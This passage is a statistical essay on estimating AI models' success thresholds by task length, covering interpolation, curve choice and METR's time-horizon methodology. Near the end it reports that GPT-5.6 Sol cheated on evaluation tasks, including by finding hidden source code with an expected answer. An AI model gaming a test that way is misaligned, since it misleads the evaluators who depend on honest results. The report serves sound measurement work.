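The three rules put the 50% threshold within 1.4 steps of each other. This agreement is little evidence that the estimates are accurate, because all three rules start from the same two scores and assume a smooth fall between them. The estimates would be about as close to each other if the true threshold were 17 or 30.

A model that succeeds on 75% of tasks up to 18 steps and on 30% of tasks from 19 to 32 steps has a 50% threshold of 18. Another model that stays at 75% up to 30 steps and then drops to 30% has a threshold of 30. At the tested sizes of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, both could have the same true success rates as the model in the worked example, and the evaluator would then report a threshold of about 24 for all three.

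A model's success rate might drop suddenly as tasks get longer, perhaps because its reasoning reaches a token limit or because some internal process stops working beyond a certain task length. Unlike comparing interpolation formulas, testing a size inside the bracket can reveal such a drop.

### Deriving the 90% threshold from the 50% one

Measuring a 90% threshold directly takes many trials. Calculating it from the 50% threshold takes fewer, but requires a formula for the whole curve, and different formulas give very different answers.

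The simplest is a constant failure rate per step. If a model gets each step right with probability $s$, independently of the other steps, and one mistake ruins the task, its success rate on $n$ steps is $s^n$. The 50% threshold is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and every other threshold is a fixed fraction of it:

$$\frac{T_q}{T_{0.5}} = \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}.$$

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model for the agents in METR's tests, with human working time in place of steps. By this formula, the 80% threshold is about one third of the 50% threshold, the 90% threshold about one seventh (0.152) and the 99% threshold about one seventieth. The model is attractive because it has only one number to estimate, and because it explains why an agent that can do one day's work half the time would finish two such days in a row only a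 quarter of the time.

In the worked example, a half-life of 23.7 steps puts the 90% threshold at 3.6 steps, which the data contradict. A model with that half-life would succeed on only 79% of 8-step tasks and would have about a 0.6% chance of getting 38 or more out of 40 right. Changing the half-life does not help, because the best fit to all 200 trials is 24.0 steps. The estimate of 3.6 is also below the 90% confidence bracket, "at least 4, below 16".

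The half-life model can be checked without fitting a curve. If the failure rate is constant, as the half-life model assumes, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The AI model succeeded on 75% of the 16-step tasks, so it should succeed on about 56% of the 32-step tasks, but it succeeded on only 30%. Its success rate falls more slowly on short tasks and faster on long ones than the half-life model predicts.

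METR's agents seem to depart from the model in the opposite direction. An analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant failure rate for them in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, $\exp\{-(t/s)^k\}$, where $s$ sets the scale and the extra parameter $k$ lets the failure rate rise ($k$ above 1) or fall ($k$ below 1) as a task goes on. The fitted values of $k$ were mostly near 0.6, which would make the 90% threshold about 1/23 of the 50% threshold, compared with one seventh under a constant rate.

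The log-logistic curve, which is the log-odds rule applied to all sizes at once, has a slope $\beta$ that sets how steeply success falls:

$$p(n) = \frac{1}{1+(n/T_{0.5})^{\beta}}, \qquad \frac{T_{0.9}}{T_{0.5}} = 9^{-1/\beta}.$$

The 90% threshold is one ninth of the 50% threshold with a slope of 1, and one third with a slope of 2. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the ratio of the 80% threshold to the 50% threshold as $4^{-1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the slope. The table applies each curve to a 50% threshold of 23.7.

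| Assumed curve | 90% threshold as a share of the 50% threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 0.11 | 2.6 |
| Constant failure rate | 0.15 | 3.6 |
| Log-logistic, slope 2 | 0.33 | 7.9 |
| Log-logistic, slope 2.8 | 0.46 | 10.8 |

The slope of 2.8 was calculated between sizes 16 and 32 in the worked example, and the resulting 90% threshold of 10.8 is close to the 10.6 obtained from the scores on either side of 90%. However, the slope is imprecise with only 40 trials at each of the two sizes, and its 95% interval is about 1.4 to 4.2. Even if the 50% threshold were exactly 23.7, the 90% threshold could be anywhere from about 5 to 14, which is nearly as wide as the confidence bracket from the direct counts.

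Varied tasks make the calculation harder still. Suppose that half of the tasks have a 1% chance of failure per step and the other half have a 10% chance. Each group follows the half-life model exactly, but the average success rate across both does not. That average falls to 50% at about 17.4 steps, so the half-life formula puts the 90% threshold at 2.6 steps, but the true threshold is 1.9. Ord's 2025 paper mentions this effect in a footnote. Zhao proves that every log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, so we can't infer from the curve's shape how failure builds up within a task.

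Such a mixture can only make the curve flatter. If the mix of difficulties is the same at every size, the success rate at double the size must be at least the square of the original rate. In the worked example the square is 56% but the measured rate is 30%, so this explanation fails too. Either the model's failure rate rises as a task goes on, or the longer tasks are harder per step.

### Curves fitted to many sizes

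With more than a few sizes, an evaluator can fit one curve to all the results instead of joining two points, which averages out some of the noise. The evaluator can also check whether the curve fits, at least within the tested range.

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, fitted both the constant-failure-rate exponential and the logistic in log time to the same results. Their data covered 3,840 attempts by 26 model configurations on 50 problems from Project Euler, an online collection of mathematics problems that require programming. Holmes and Schmitt defined a problem's size as the geometric mean of the five fastest human solution times.

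The next table gives thresholds for three models in minutes of human time. The 90% values are calculated from the published 50% and 80% values using the formulas above.

| Model | 50%, exponential | 50%, logistic | 90%, exponential | 90%, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 244 | 257 | 37 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 194 | 154 | 29 | 52 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14 | 22 | 2 | 10 |

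The choice of curve hardly matters for GPT-5.4. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the two curves give 50% thresholds that differ by a factor of about 1.5 and 90% thresholds that differ by a factor of nearly 5. The exponential has no parameter for steepness, so it cannot fit a success rate that stays high and then falls quickly.

A good fit doesn't guarantee a well-measured threshold either. The exponential fits GPT-5.4's results with an $R^2$ of 0.994 on six groups of problems, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But the half-life moves from 3.76 to 5.01 hours when Holmes and Schmitt change the number of groups from five to eight. They also drop any group with no successes, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and so discard the strongest evidence of failure.

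For the strongest models, only three or four of the problems took humans longer than the fitted 50% threshold. Holmes and Schmitt therefore describe these thresholds as summaries of the fitted curve, not observed crossings. The 90% interval for GPT-5.4's 50% threshold runs from 2.7 to 10.1 hours. Its 80% threshold of 1.35 hours has a narrower interval, from 0.9 to 2.3 hours, because many more problems are near that length. The 50% threshold is usually the easiest to locate, but not when so few of the problems are that long. In the worst case, a version of Grok 4 Fast with an added problem-solving loop, tested on only 19 problems, had a fitted 50% threshold of 1.7 hours and an interval whose upper limit was above 100 hours.

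A much denser data set supports interpolation better. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) measured how many rules GPT-4o mini could follow at once. Each rule told the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program could check every replacement. The test produced 642,430 replacements from 2,958 requests.

Kutomanov measured the success rate in small ranges of each factor, such as the number of rules or the position of a word, before fitting smooth formulas. According to these formulas, the capacity, meaning the number of rules at which 95% of replacements are right, is about 37 or 38. When every word in the text had to be replaced, the capacity was 18 or 19. The uncertainty calculation allows for some requests being harder than others, which matters because each request supplied over 200 replacements on average. The 95% applies to individual replacements,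 so the chance of getting a whole text right is much lower.

Those formulas describe one model. Kutomanov also reviews an earlier test, IFScale, which asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 given words in a business report. Some models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost flawless up to a critical number of words and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined in roughly a straight line, and GPT-4o declined exponentially. If models differ this much on one task, an evaluator can't assume that one model's curve has the same shape as another's.

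### A test at every length

Dai and Fan's counting study shows how interpolation on a sparse grid would work, because it includes results at the lengths such a grid would skip. Dai and Fan asked each model to count identical items without tools, once at every length (see the first section). No scan went beyond 3,000 items.

Dai and Fan ran 296 scans on the 205 models because they tested some both with and without reasoning. In the scans that ended because of wrong answers, the median counting limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. The work on commercial models cost about $200, so when a task is cheap to run, testing every size may be easier than defending an interpolation.

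**The fit.** One question per length gives a string of right and wrong answers instead of a success rate at each length. The two-rate fit described in the previous section turns this string into a threshold. Suppose the cut comes after the $k$-th of $n$ lengths, with observed success rates $\hat p_1$ before it and $\hat p_2$ after it. The log-likelihood of the record is then

$$k\,h(\hat p_1) + (n-k)\,h(\hat p_2), \qquad\text{where}\quad h(p) = p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

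The fitted threshold is the cut that maximizes this quantity, provided that $\hat p_1$ is above one half and $\hat p_2$ is below it. Without that condition, a long record of perfect answers followed by 95% correct answers could put the threshold where the model became only slightly less reliable.

Two rates always fit at least as well as one, so Dai and Fan accept a cut only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than $\ln n$. This is the Bayesian information criterion, a standard penalty for extra parameters. If no cut passes, they report a lower limit. The median accepted cut raised the log-likelihood by 40, well above the required 4.6 to 6.9.

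In the worked example, the same fit puts the best cut after size 16, with success rates of 90% below the cut and 16% above it. The grid has no sizes between 16 and 32, so the fit adds no information beyond the bracket.

The confidence interval contains every cut whose log-likelihood is within a set allowance of the best one. The usual allowance of 1.92 assumes a quantity that varies smoothly, but a cut can only jump from one tested length to the next. In simulations with a known cut, intervals with the usual allowance contained it only 86% to 87% of the time. Dai and Fan therefore simulate 200 records from each fitted model and set the allowance so that the intervals from 95% of them include the true cut. This raised coverage to 94% for scans of fixed length. The median interval was only four lengths wide.

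A scan stops once the fit has found a cut and the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate above the cut is below one half. After 50 right answers, four wrong answers in a row are enough to stop it. Stopping this early leaves little evidence above the cut, so coverage falls to between 90% and 92% under this rule. A scan also stops after ten replies in a row without a readable number.

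As the previous section explained, the first wrong answer is a poor estimate of the threshold, because it can come far too early. Suppose a model answers 98% of questions correctly up to length 300 and then fails. In half of all scans that test every length, the first failure comes by length 35. Testing only every fifth length raises that to 175, even though the model is the same.

In Dai and Fan's thinning test, the fitted threshold moved by a median of only one item when they kept every second length, and two items when they kept every fifth. This supports using moderately thinned grids. It provides little evidence about grids that double the length at each step, because at a length of 300, a step of five is an increase of less than 2%.

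### What a doubling grid would have shown

Claude Fable 5's results show the problem with sparse grids. In its full scan, the model counted correctly at almost every length up to a fitted threshold of 317. Dai and Fan later tested it five more times around that length and combined the results. Accuracy was at least 80% at 313 items and had fallen to 20% by 345.

A doubling grid would have included 256 and 512, and scores would almost certainly have been near perfect at 256 and near zero at 512. The bracket "at least 256, below 512" would have been correct. Interpolating in size would have put the 50% threshold at about 384, which is 21% too high, and interpolating in log size would have put it at about 362, which is 14% too high. The half-life formula would have been far less accurate for the 90% threshold, putting it at 48 items.

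When the scores at the two ends are close to 100% and 0%, every rule simply returns the middle of the bracket on its own scale. The scores no longer carry any information about where inside the bracket the fall occurs. Here are four of the models that Dai and Fan rescanned:

| Model | Fall from 80% to 20% | Fitted threshold | Bracket on a doubling grid | Middle in log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
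| GPT-5 | 98 to 107 | 101 | 64 to 128 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 205 to 216 | 208 | 128 to 256 | 181 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 313 to 345 | 317 | 256 to 512 | 362 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 347 to 391 | 352 | 256 to 512 | 362 |

The errors run from 13% too low to 14% too high. If performance falls suddenly between two tested sizes, one double the other, the midpoint in log size can be up to 29% too low or 41% too high as an estimate of the threshold. The midpoint in size can be up to 25% too low or 50% too high.

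Interpolation also hides differences between models. Grok 4.5's fitted threshold was 140 and Grok 4.6's was 226, 61% higher. Both fall between the tested sizes 128 and 256, so if both models scored near 100% at 128 and near 0% at 256, interpolation would give them the same estimate of about 181.

The combined results may understate how suddenly individual scans fall. Dai and Fan averaged over five items on either side of each length and over five scans with slightly different limits, and both kinds of averaging make the fall look more gradual. Not every model in their study falls so steeply, though. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 80% to 20% between 93 and 134 items, a range equal to 43% of its threshold, compared with 5% for GPT-5.4.

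Testing every length does not make the result exact either. The original interval for Claude Fable 5 was 316 to 329, but only one of the five later scans (330, 330, 341, 328 and 337) fell inside it. The interval covers only the uncertainty in locating the cut within one record and leaves out the variation between records.

Those five scans started close to the expected limit, so they could not have found a much lower one. Five scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash that started from shorter lengths gave limits of 290, 370, 346, 386 and 394, so the highest was 36% above the lowest. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 89 on its first scan and 64 on its second. Setting a model's randomness to zero doesn't necessarily make its limits repeatable. Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested that way, first had a limit of 320, then limits from 370 to 424 in later scans.

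Dai and Fan do not interpret differences of 20% to 30% between two models tested once each. Differences of that size between interpolated thresholds are also hard to interpret, and they have a further source of error because it is unknown where the success rate falls between the two tested sizes.

### When to interpolate

An evaluator should interpolate between two tested sizes only with evidence that the success rate falls gradually between them. That evidence can come from tests at intermediate sizes or from a finer scan of the same model on the same task. Scores far from both 0% and 100% at the two tested sizes suggest a gradual fall, but they don't rule out a sudden drop.

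Testing one more size between the two often provides enough evidence to judge the interpolation. In the worked example, the three rules predict a success rate between 49% and 53% at size 24. A model that stayed at 75% until a sudden drop beyond size 24 would get at least 27 out of 40 right at that size about 90% of the time, compared with about 2% for a model at 50%. If the new score is near 20 out of 40, a threshold of "about 24" is reasonable, as long as the evaluator also reports the rule and the bracket. If the score is 30, interpolation has failed and the new bracket is "at least 24, below 32".

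The evaluator should report only the bracket when the scores jump from near 100% to near 0%, when the formulas disagree by enough to affect the decision, or when the decision depends on an untested size inside the bracket. A censored threshold can't be interpolated, because it has a score on only one side. A 90% threshold calculated from results around 50% should not be reported as a measurement.

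By this standard, the 90% threshold in the worked example should be reported as a bracket. The three rules give estimates between 9.5 and 10.6, but the trials have not shown that the model reaches 90% at size 8, and a few more failures there would move the estimate below 8. The counts support "at least 4, below 16" with 95% confidence, and narrowing that range requires more trials at size 8.

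## How the choice of curve moved METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons come from a curve fitted to results on a large suite of software tasks. For most models, the choice among reasonable curves makes little difference. But Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured by March 2026, completed so much of the suite that few tasks were left to show where its success rate falls below 50%. Its 50% horizon is about 12 hours on METR's standard curve and about 8 hours on some others.

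### From attempts to a time horizon

The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a skilled human between one second and 30 hours. They belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. There are 66 single-step tasks that take seconds, 157 longer software tasks, and 5 machine-learning research tasks, known as RE-Bench, which METR counts as eight hours each. METR pays professionals to do a task and uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as its length. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length.

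Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Tasks with a graded score need a pass mark, which Kwa and colleagues set at human level. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR then fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, separately for each model:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}.$$

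Here $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. This is the log-logistic curve from the previous section, with $h$ in place of $T_{0.5}$. Solving for the length at which the success rate is $q$ gives

$$T_q = h\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

METR publishes only the 50% and 80% values.

METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, to stop large families from dominating the fit. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

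METR computes the confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Resampling at all three levels accounts for the dependence between similar tasks and between repeated attempts at the same task.

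These intervals are wide. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to METR's discussion of the time horizon's limitations, the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Even so, the intervals leave out two sources of error, because the bootstrap treats the logistic shape as correct and the task lengths as exact.

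### The regularisation error

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting code, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The code was meant to find the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely, but it also subtracted a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularisation, to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but here the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow.

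The effect on the 50% horizon depended on the model. It was too high for strong models and too low for weak ones. The reason lies in two equations that the best fit without a penalty has to satisfy:

$$\sum w\,(S-p) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum w\,(S-p)\ln t = 0,$$

where the sums run over all tasks, $w$ is a task's weight, $S$ is the model's observed success rate on it and $p$ is the rate on the curve.

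The first equation still holds with the penalty, so the weighted total of successes predicted by the curve must equal the observed total. Making the curve shallower around $h$ lowers $p$ for tasks shorter than $h$ and raises it for longer ones. When a model is strong, nearly all the tasks are shorter than $h$, so the predicted total drops and $h$ has to increase to compensate. When a model is weak, most tasks are longer than $h$, so the predicted total rises and $h$ has to decrease. The 80% horizons were generally too low for all models.

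### Why results far from the threshold move it

The second equation determines the slope. It multiplies each difference between the observed and fitted rates by the logarithm of the task's length, so a surprising result far from the 50% horizon has a large effect.

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 12 hours and its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. On that curve, the model should succeed on 98% of 1-minute tasks and 60% of 6-hour tasks. Because the first sum is zero, $\ln t - \ln h$ can replace $\ln t$ in the second. A failure on a 1-minute task then contributes $0.98 \times \ln 720$, or about 6.5, and a failure on a 6-hour task contributes $0.60 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.4, so the short-task failure pulls the slope down about 15 times as hard.

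METR tested how much this matters by changing Opus 4.6's results to show success on every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. By the formula above, the 90% horizon would have roughly tripled, from about 18 minutes to between 50 minutes and an hour.

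The ratio between the published 50% and 80% horizons also changed. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, the ratio is about ten, but it falls to a little over four if the model is given perfect scores on the short tasks. So occasional failures on easy tasks may explain much of the apparent gap between what this model can do half the time and what it can do reliably.

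The same thing can happen in the worked example. The next table gives thresholds from logistic curves fitted to the usual counts and to slightly changed counts, using either all five sizes or only sizes 4, 8 and 16.

| Sizes used | Change to the counts | Fitted 50% threshold | Fitted 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 64 | None | 23.1 | 11.3 |
| 4 to 64 | 36 correct at size 4 instead of 40 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
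| 4 to 64 | 8 correct at size 64 instead of 1 | 26.6 | 9.8 |
| 4 to 16 | None | 22.8 | 11.1 |
| 4 to 16 | 36 correct at size 4 instead of 40 | 59.2 | 6.5 |

With all five sizes, four failures on the easiest tasks barely change the 50% threshold, because the poor scores at sizes 32 and 64 constrain the curve. Without those two sizes, the same four failures raise the threshold from 23 to 59. They make the curve shallower, and there are no results on long tasks to show that it now falls too slowly. Opus 4.6 has a milder version of this problem. METR found that it was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially with perfect scores on short tasks.

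The third row of the table shows why METR's 80% horizon is not measured independently of the rest of the curve. Seven more successes at size 64 make the curve shallower and lower the 90% threshold from 11.3 to 9.8, even though no result near the 90% level changed. The METR author quoted above warns that doing better on tasks near a model's 20% horizon can likewise lower its 80% horizon. The curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom cannot move separately. The author would prefer a flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer, but says that the suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

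### Alternative curves

METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. Some of them assign a higher probability to failures on easy tasks. One caps the success rate at 99.5%, since people also fail trivial tasks perhaps once in 100 or 200 attempts. Another replaces the logistic curve with a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly.

Another group of methods changes how the fit counts errors. Under maximum likelihood, a failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success adds $-\ln 0.001$, or 6.9, to the loss, about ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50%. Under squared error, the two failures add about 1 and 0.25, so the first counts only about four times as much as the second. METR also tried methods with no fixed formula for the whole curve, including isotonic regression and a rolling average over tasks of similar length.

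For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from these methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of about 2. The standard curve's estimates are near one end of each range. Compared with that curve, reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most of these results are still inside METR's confidence intervals, more because the intervals are wide than because the curves agree.

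METR then checked which curves best predict new results. It left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and compared its predictions with the model's success on the missing family. The most accurate method was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at only about 8 hours 20 minutes. Apparently the results are too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each model. But the standard logistic, the Weibull curve and a local regression were nearly equal in accuracy, so this check does not show which horizon is correct. It also cannot test predictions for tasks longer than any in the suite.

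All the logistic versions assume that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed that assumption by fitting a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI, using results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their horizons also predicted held-out results better.

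This flat stretch is a particular problem for horizons at high success levels. If a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult than a 5-minute one, a small error in the estimated success rate can move the horizon from 5 minutes to 20. The 90% horizon of 18 minutes that the standard curve implies for Opus 4.6 falls in this region. If the counts in that region support it, an evaluator would do better to report a success rate near 90% for tasks of several minutes to half an hour than to quote the 18 minutes.

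### A few tasks can carry the estimate

Of METR's 228 tasks, 34 (about 15%) are public, including all five from RE-Bench. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that difference comes from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. The tasks are public, so Opus 4.6 could have seen them in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 is also especially good at other tasks that involve optimising a program. METR concludes that the scores are probably genuine and that the fall shows how much a few tasks can matter.

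Critics had made a similar complaint about the original suite. One counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, where the best models' horizons lay for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours and on none of those lasting two to four hours. From these rates alone, its 50% horizon would fall somewhere between the two groups, but METR's curve put it at 59 minutes, below both. The failures in the longer group, which had only six tasks, pulled the whole curve down.

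The mismatch justifies looking at the counts, but it does not prove that 59 minutes is wrong. The 60% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the true rate for one- to two-hour tasks could be below 50%. The six longer tasks were mostly cybersecurity contests, and the critic suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model on such work. If so, the zero would reflect the type of task more than its length.

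Fitting only the tasks near the threshold would not make up for having too few of them. When another reader of METR's data replaced the logistic curve with a local regression, which relies mostly on nearby tasks, the confidence intervals became somewhat wider. A logistic curve gives narrower intervals because it also uses results from distant tasks to estimate the threshold, so the estimate can change when those results do.

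### Errors in the task lengths

METR's curve treats each task's length as known, but people take very different times to complete the same task. METR calculates from tasks with several successful human attempts that about 80% of individual times are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length. Researchers' estimates of task length are less accurate, with 80% within a factor of 4.

Errors in the recorded task times bias the results even if they are as likely to be too high as too low. Because the times are noisy, the longest ones tend to be overestimates. A model that succeeds on those tasks appears to have completed longer tasks than it has, which raises the 50% horizon of models that can do tasks near the longest in the suite. The 80% horizon usually comes out too low, because it is more sensitive to long tasks that METR has recorded as short. When a model fails one of these, it appears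 to have failed a short task, which makes the curve shallower.

METR first tried a simple remedy, recording every task above 8 hours as 8 hours long. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. It then used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which estimates the effect of noise by adding more of it:

1. Multiply the task lengths by random errors of about the size already present, and refit the curve. Repeat this 200 times at each of several noise levels $\lambda$, where $\lambda = 1$ adds as much noise as METR thinks the data already contain.
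2. Fit the trend $H(\lambda) = H(0)\,e^{\gamma\lambda}$, where $H(0)$ is the horizon from the original data.
3. Extend the trend back to $\lambda = -1$, which stands for data without noise.

Here are the results for Opus 4.6. The uncorrected horizons, except for the 11 hours 59 minutes, are approximate because they are calculated from METR's corrected values and percentage changes.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 50%, corrected | 80% horizon | 80%, corrected |
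|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic capped at 99.5% | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |
| Local regression | not reported | none | 1 h 7 min | 1 h 23 min |

After the correction, the four formulas agree much more closely, giving 50% horizons of about 7 to 8 hours. The choice of tasks then matters far more than the choice of curve, since using only the private tasks lowers all four horizons to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes.

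The correction is very uncertain because it extends a trend to a noise level that nobody can observe. When METR added about as much noise as the data already had, the change in Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from zero to a 150% increase. METR says it cannot rule out a true correction anywhere between zero and 60%.

The local regression has no corrected 50% horizon because its success rate sometimes never fell below 50% after METR added noise. A local fit follows the observed rates, so it never crosses 50% if the model keeps succeeding on at least half of the longest tasks. A falling logistic curve always crosses 50% somewhere, even if that is far beyond the longest task. In the simulated data sets where the local fit never crossed, the 50% threshold was therefore censored, and a logistic curve would have hidden this by giving an estimate anyway.

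Other doubts about task lengths suggest longer horizons. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the two longer sets of tasks succeeded, and METR ignored the times of the rest. But if someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task may well take longer than that. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR left out the failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

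ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the confidence intervals by only 14%. A consistent error in those times would matter much more. If METR's human testers as a group were faster or slower than intended by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3.

### Typical tasks and random tasks

A sharper dispute is over what an 80% horizon means. Tasks that take humans the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI model. The reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* therefore models each task's difficulty as an average that depends on human time, plus a random part. It uses item response theory, a method developed for exams, where students and questions both vary. The fit is Bayesian, so the results also depend on starting assumptions.

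This gives two possible 80% horizons. The first is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty. The second, which the reanalysis calls "marginal", is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a random task, averaging over easy and hard ones.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) of completing a typical one-hour task. Half of all one-hour tasks are easier, with odds 20 times better, and half are harder, with odds 20 times worse. The model then succeeds on 99% of the easier tasks and 17% of the harder ones, or 58% overall. Its success rate on the easier tasks can be at most 20 percentage points above 80%, but its rate on the harder ones can fall much further below. The random-task 80% horizon is therefore shorter than an hour. At the 50% level, the success rates on the two halves (95% and 5%) average to 50%, so both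 definitions give the same horizon.

In the reanalysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure is about 15 minutes. Even the strongest model in the comparison has a random-task horizon of only about 6 minutes. The reanalysis at first concluded that METR measures the typical-task horizon and so overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold for practical purposes.

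Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original paper, replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the random-task version. The points near one hour on METR's graph include every attempt at every task of about that length, easy or hard. METR could not have calculated a typical-task horizon, because it never estimates the average difficulty at each length. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, added that a curve fitted without a separate difficulty for each task becomes shallower when the tasks vary more in difficulty.

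The reanalyst conceded that it was wrong to call METR's values typical-task horizons, but doubted that they were random-task horizons either, because METR never explicitly averages over the spread in difficulty. Kwa and Barry have the better argument. If a model always solves half of the one-hour tasks and never solves the other half, METR's data show 50% success at one hour without explicit averaging, and this is the average that Nguyen and Fithian's definition of the success curve requires. It is still doubtful whether the logistic shape describes that average well near 80%.

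Barry had built another Bayesian model that uses the same definition, averaging over random tasks, but its 80% horizons for the best models were about twice METR's, whereas those from the reanalysis were about a tenth of METR's. He suggested that the two analyses differ because the reanalysis treats tasks with human times and tasks with researchers' estimates alike. If an estimate is badly wrong, the task looks unusually easy or hard for its length, which exaggerates the spread in difficulty. Barry calculated the horizons using only tasks with human times, but he says only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have them.

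The reanalyst stood by the short horizons, provided the recorded human times are correct, but accepted that 80% horizons depend heavily on the starting assumptions. For one model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa compared the reanalysis's 80% horizon of 5 minutes for a random task with METR's 42 minutes. Barry's result would be roughly double METR's. The choice of noise model thus changes the 80% horizon by a factor of more than ten, far more than the factor of 2 between METR's alternative curves.

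### The edge of the suite

METR's task suite could not support a single figure for Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, so METR reported it as "at least 16 hours". When METR added the model to its public tracker in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. A lower limit is the right way to report this result, but it marks where the suite stops being reliable and is not the lower end of a 95% interval.

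In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much a few disputed successes can matter there. METR found that it cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. For example, the model found hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task. In its post on the evaluation, METR (2026) gives three 50% horizons:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
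|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time human work. The 270-hour figure is nine times the length of the longest task, so it depends entirely on how the logistic curve continues beyond the data. Even under the standard rule, the interval extends past the length of the longest task.

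A more defensible estimate treats the disputed attempts like truncated answers, counting them as failures for the lower end of the range and as successes for the upper end. The 50% horizon is then at least 5 hours, with no upper limit. METR judged from other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results of METR's November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work and some tasks estimated to take humans much longer.

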